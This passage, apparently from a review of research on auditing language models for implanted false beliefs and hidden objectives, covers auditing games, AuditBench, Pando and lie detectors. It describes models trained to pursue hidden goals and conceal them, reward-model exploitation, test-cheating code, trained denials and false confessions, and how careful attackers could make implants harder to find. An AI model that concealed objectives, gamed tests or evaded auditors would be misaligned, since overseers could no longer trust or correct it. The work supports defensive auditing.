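M normally varies widely between facts, because the model follows some passages and not others. When the passages stated a false answer, the edits reduced the spread of M by 36 percent, while random weight changes of the same size reduced it by only 2 percent. The model's confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether it was correct. In the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. In a separate test that gave the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 percent.

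An unchanged MMLU score is therefore no evidence that a model is unedited. Perplexity on ordinary text did change, rising from 9.80 to 28.96, but an auditor would need the original figure to recognise 28.96 as unusual. Likewise, they would need the original spread to recognise that it had shrunk. The side effect came from a thousand edits, and a single edited fact would presumably change the model's handling of evidence much less.

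### With no reference at all

An auditor without a clean model can still compare the suspect model's layers with each other, ask the model about surprising beliefs, or let it write from an almost empty prompt. Each method works only in some cases.

If the auditor trains a detector on practice facts implanted in a copy of the suspect model, the suspect can serve as the clean reference for those facts. The suspect can't serve as a clean reference for a belief implanted before the copy was made, because the copy contains that belief too.

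Without a reference, the auditor doesn't know what is normal for this model. An unusually confident answer or an odd preference for one topic might come from tampering, or the model might have had it since its original training. Other public models can give a rough idea of the normal range, but Qwen's results against the panel show how far an ordinary release can fall outside it.

### Changed or tampered with

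Even with an exact copy of the original, an auditor can learn only that someone changed the model, and legitimate training changes models too. When Minder and colleagues compared base models with their ordinary chat versions, they found almost no readable trace of the chat training. They did find a faint trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images, and the agent could sometimes identify the purpose of the training from that trace. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered the content of ordinary reasoning datasets from models finetuned on them, sometimes including the exact wording of the prompts.

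An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, also appeared in text from models trained on each of the five false accounts. The language model that generated the training documents used her name in 25 to 56 percent of those on four of the topics. Like "Sarah Chen" in Apollo's documents, her name suggests that a model was trained on generated text, but that text may have been accurate.

Auditors can't reliably infer intent from the strength of a trace. A company that finetunes a model only on its own product manuals could leave a strong trace, while a saboteur who mixes a lot of ordinary text into the training data could leave almost none. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate tampering from harmless differences between models, and that comparing a model before and after training can't establish intent.

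To call a change tampering, an auditor needs evidence from outside the two models, such as the publisher's account of the training. If the publisher says it trained the model only to summarise news, and the comparison reveals false claims about the approval of a drug, the mismatch is suspicious. Youssef and colleagues describe a case where someone hides a few political edits in a news model. The topic of those edits would fit the declared training, so the auditor would have to check the individual claims, and a false one might still come from an error in a news article.

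A comparison that finds nothing doesn't show that the suspect model is free of implanted beliefs. Subtraction removes whatever the two models share, including any false belief that someone implanted in an earlier model from which both were developed.

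## Do internal tools improve whole audits?

Most of the experiments described so far gave the auditor a head start, such as a list of facts, a set of known edits or a clean copy of the model. In a whole audit, the auditor starts with a model and has to find out whether anything is wrong with it. This means deciding what to ask, noticing what is odd and working out the cause. An internal tool that scores well when tested on its own may add little to a whole audit, because the auditor could have learned the same thing by talking to the model, or may not know how to use the tool's output.

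### An objective built on false beliefs

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up such an audit as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired the implanted beliefs on which its objective rested. The model first trained on generated documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly showed that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing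 so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows about the supposed biases and exploits them, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Internal tools played some part, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' inspection of sparse autoencoder features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a group that includes Marks, write that success in earlier versions of the game relied crucially on access to the training data. A search of that data may turn up the false documents themselves, but an outsider who has downloaded a model of unknown history usually can't search it.

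Four human teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can play twice. In 2025 Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports the results. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used the game to develop the agent, so agents may win less often on an unfamiliar model.

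Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. A further comparison weakens the case for interpretability. Agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, including the false documents, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder was a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, it located the belief only for an auditor who already had the documents that implanted it.

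### Turning internal states into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a tool that needs no such data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the suspect:

1. The first, V, receives one internal state h from the suspect and writes a short description of it.
2. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state.
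3. Training changes both models to reduce the average error

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the state harder to rebuild. But the formula does not reward a description for being true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. They are more reliable about general themes than about specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

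Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden objective in the auditing game 12 to 15 percent of the time without any training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that an internal tool can reveal an implanted belief that an auditor would otherwise miss, although at least 85 percent of the audits with the tool failed. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

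In a typical case where the tool helped, the agent first got the model to behave oddly, for instance by asking for a recipe. It then ran the tool on the answer and read in the output that the chocolate in the recipe was an instance of a known reward-model bias. The tool helped agents connect an odd behaviour to the belief behind it, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search just the data from the first training stage, they found the false documents almost at once, and the tool didn't help further.

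The choice of layer affected the results. The researchers read the states at a layer just before the middle of the model, because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Tools trained on a layer two thirds of the way through identified particular biases but not the idea that connects them. This supports the case for localization. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study to consult, and trying several layers takes a lot of computing. Training the tool for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, which may make the choice of layer matter less. It also found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks.

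### A case from a production model

Test models are certain to contain something for a tool to find, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool on a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the tool's descriptions of internal states suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

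The internal tool did more here than confirm what the researchers already suspected, but this case differs from discovering an implanted belief in a model of unknown history. Any user could see that the replies were in the wrong language, the developer could check the explanation against the training data, and the cause was accidental. The model's mistaken belief was also about the person it was talking to, so no list of facts about the world would have included it.

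### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, criticising proposed AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. These are tendencies rather than false facts, so the results apply only partly to implanted beliefs.

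The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 example conversations mixed with the same number of ordinary ones. The other was synthetic document finetuning, with 40,000 documents about invented tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method that only showed it good denials or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. These combinations produced four versions of each behaviour.

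An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 tool configurations. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 configurations it had one additional tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table shows the share of successful runs for some configurations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internal states | Success |
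|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings of raw text for the suspect to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the suspect to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the suspect's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

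The three best tools used only text. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 percent for the best tool that uses internal states.

How much internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. For models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment, agents did worse with an internal tool than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

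Models with implanted beliefs are most like the models trained on documents, which were the easiest to audit. Having these models continue raw text succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs with the weaker concealment and 82.6 percent with the stronger, probably because they had learned the behaviour from raw text and learned to deny it only in conversation. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered false facts similarly, by letting finetuned models write from an almost empty prompt. An auditor who suspects document training should probably try raw text continuation before any internal tool.

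### Why good evidence did not always help

Internal tools sometimes produced the right clue. When the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, an agent with chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents with the weaker concealment. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, which describes internal states in words, raised it to 14. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two of the text-only tools.

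In other cases the agents had a clue but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were directly relevant, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools also distracted the agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads.

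Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce accurate evidence without making the investigator more successful. The gap also appears with text-only tools. Without the helper model, the agent did no better with raw text continuation than with chat, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. A stronger investigator might get more out of every tool, so the ranking could change. Still, because of this gap, the accuracy of a probe or an edit detector, measured alone, poorly predicts how much the method will add to an audit.

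The scoring is also more lenient than a real audit, where an auditor with ten hypotheses would still have to find out which one is right. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent accuses a clean model. If few models in practice have hidden behaviors, even a low rate of false alarms could make most accusations wrong. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. That result is encouraging, but it covers only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

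### Training a model to report on itself

Shenoy and colleagues trained models to describe their own hidden behaviour. They made several hundred finetuned copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its behaviour when prompted. The auditor adds the same adapter to a suspect model and prompts it to describe what is unusual about itself. The auditor needs the model's weights and many practice models built from the same base, but does not need to read internal states or know where the behaviour is stored.

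On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool in the same comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for raw text continuation. *WaXup* (2026) reports that such adapters quickly memorise their practice models, and that adding merged versions of those models to the training improves the adapters' performance on AuditBench.

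*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also trains models to report hidden objectives. It notes that this has an advantage over probes, which can indicate whether a model has a hidden objective but not what it is. An auditor who doesn't know the topic needs to learn the objective itself.

Two results from Shenoy and colleagues are directly relevant to models whose history is unknown. They applied the adapter to a Llama model rebuilt to have the same hidden objective as in the 2025 game. With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would still have had to infer the belief that connects the biases.

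The other result concerns behaviour that was already in the model from which the researchers made their practice copies, which is the situation an auditor without a clean base model would face. When two hidden behaviours were added after the adapter's training, models reported them in 22 and 26 percent of answers. When the behaviours were there from the start, the rates were more than halved, to 8 and 10 percent, though the adapter still revealed something that direct questions had not.

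### Models that give no reason, or a false one

Sheshadri and colleagues' agents could learn a lot by talking to the model they were auditing. Internal tools ought to be most useful when such conversations reveal little. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test this. They finetuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For instance, a model might receive ten details about a car but use only two of them to decide whether to buy it. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated details.

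An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. It might also see the reasons the model gave or the output of one internal tool. The researchers express the most a tool can add as

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where A is the best achievable accuracy, D is the set of decisions seen, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much W reveals about a decision Y on a new case X once everything else is known. If conversation with the model already reveals all that the tool does, I is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy. An experiment that never tries conversation may therefore give a tool credit for information that was available anyway.

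| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The reasons the model gives | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

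When the model explained its decisions truthfully, its explanations were the most useful evidence. Otherwise, the best tools were the two based on gradients, which estimate how much the decision would change if a detail of the input changed. Relevance patching refines this approach. The other internal tools were no more useful than seeing the decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a detail was part of the hidden rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but at most about 2 percent for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Those two tools mainly picked up which details were present in the input, whether or not the model used them. The search for implanted facts has the same problem. An internal state may carry "Paris" because the prompt mentions France, so finding it there doesn't show that the model relies on it for its answer.

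Gradients help, but only modestly. A simple program with no access to the models' internals scored 78.5 percent on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. It tried decision rules until it found ones that fitted the ten examples. The program had an advantage because the form of the rule was built into it. An auditor looking for a false belief usually has a similar advantage, since beliefs take the form of claims that the auditor can ask about.

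### The training of test models affects the results

All of these comparisons rely on models that researchers altered on purpose, and the way they altered them may make internal tools look better or worse than they are. Szablewski and colleagues measured this effect by implanting the same trait in different models with different training techniques. They used seven techniques to make 61 test models, each with about 1 billion parameters. The traits were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often, because a trait that shows more often is easier to find.

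Results still varied widely, and a tool that revealed a trait clearly in one model could fail on another that behaved the same way. No training technique consistently produced the easiest models to read across traits, tools and types of model. But one of the most realistic techniques, which worked the trait into an open model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, often produced models that were harder to read. Models that had learned the trait from another model's answers were generally much harder still. Like the results with diluted training data, this suggests that internal tools would do worse against a careful attacker than on the usual test models.

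Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that implanting a trait often damages the rest of the model. They sampled 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7 percent of the original model's. When asked for its reasons, one released model wrote nothing, but a version retrained by a gentler method gave some. In such cases a model's silence may come from the damage, which makes conversation look less useful than it would be with an undamaged model.

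The damage also affected an internal tool, the logit lens, which tended to become more useful where retraining restored more of a Pando model's general ability. Across 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also tended to reveal traits more clearly in those with better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Nineteen models can't establish the cause. But since realistic training and damage can both hide a trait, no single correction would turn a benchmark score into an estimate for real models.

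### Confessions from an unmodified model

The easiest audit is to ask the model whether it is hiding anything. When asked about surprising beliefs, the models in Slocum and colleagues' study often named their implanted claim. Such admissions are evidence of tampering only if models without implanted beliefs rarely make them, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that one widely used model makes them often.

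Researchers asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related training. By their count it made four false admissions, though they list five. It agreed that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose to users, but denied having a secret objective. A version trained to have a hidden objective was no more consistent. It admitted to a hidden objective, denied a secret one, and falsely confessed to a plan to take over the world.

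Some models make false confessions more often than others. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours, the unmodified Llama did so 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models. This affects research as well as audits, because AuditBench's models and many other test models are built on Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor can allow for false confessions by asking the same questions of a related model without the implanted behaviour, if there is one, and by treating a confession as a lead to follow up.

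Cooney and colleagues tested three lie detectors that auditors might use to sort true admissions and denials from false ones. Two use a model's internal states and one uses its output probabilities. On models that were only instructed to lie, each detector's median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Even a perfect lie detector would miss most successful implants, because a model that believes a false claim isn't lying when it repeats it.

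### Checking the answers

An auditor can also ask the model about the world rather than about itself, and compare its answers with reliable sources. Anyone who asks how Kansas voted on abortion in August 2022 and looks up the official result will catch the claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, a reference model or any knowledge of how the attacker worked. This check also finds errors that nobody planted, which matter just as much to users.

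This works because a false belief meant to mislead ordinary users has to appear when they ask about its topic. A backdoor, by contrast, can stay hidden until someone types a secret trigger, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test will find. If the attacker limits the false answer to certain users or phrases, the auditor's questions may miss it, but most of the people it was meant for won't see it either. The auditor should still ask in several ways, since an edit may affect only one wording of a fact.

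Fact-checking is much weaker when the attacker wants the belief to influence what the model does rather than what it says. The model in the 2025 game was trained to put chocolate in the recipes without mentioning the invented Oxford paper. Describing the paper would have exposed the belief, because anyone could have searched for the paper and failed to find it. The descriptions of internal states helped because a belief of this kind can affect the model's behavior without the model ever stating it.

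Internal tools are also more useful when the topic is unknown, because even a rough clue such as "cake baking" or "AI regulation" shortens the list of claims to check. Text-only methods often supply such clues too, so it makes sense to try them first and use internal tools only when they find nothing.

A model might hold a false belief that fact-checking can't settle, such as one about an unpublished trial, a company's private plans or an event that sources still dispute. Internal tools can't show whether the belief is true either, because they measure how the model represents a claim or how the claim got there. But evidence that someone recently trained the model to believe the claim would still be a good reason not to rely on its answer.
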